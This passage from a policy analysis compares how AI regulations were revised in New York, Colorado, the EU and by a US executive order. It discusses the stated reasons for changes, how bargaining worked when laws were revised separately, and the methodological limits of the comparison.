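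The reasons given for these changes were not consistently better either. Hochul rightly objected that the June bill lacked specificity, but that does not explain why she wanted to cut fines by 90%. Trump ordered his review after he had revoked Biden's order. Colorado's legislators had years of argument to draw on, but they passed the final text in less than two weeks. The EU took nearly eight months over its AI omnibus but did not carry out an impact assessment.

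The clearest advantage of revising the laws separately was in the bargaining. New York's legislators gave up the ban on release and got a specialist regulator and a faster reporting deadline than California's, so both sides of the trade concerned frontier safety. Supporters of Colorado's old law also kept protections for the people it covered, who can at least learn about a decision and challenge it. The White House's 2026 offer, by contrast, was to give protections against quite different harms in exchange for the loss of state AI laws.

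Three cases cannot establish how much it matters whether a change comes in an omnibus package, especially when all three are American and one is an executive order. All three also succeeded in changing a duty, so comparing them would miss failed attempts, such as those to amend Colorado's law in the 2025 session. Separate bills may fail more often than packages. A better test would count every serious attempt to weaken an AI duty and compare how often separate bills and packages succeeded.
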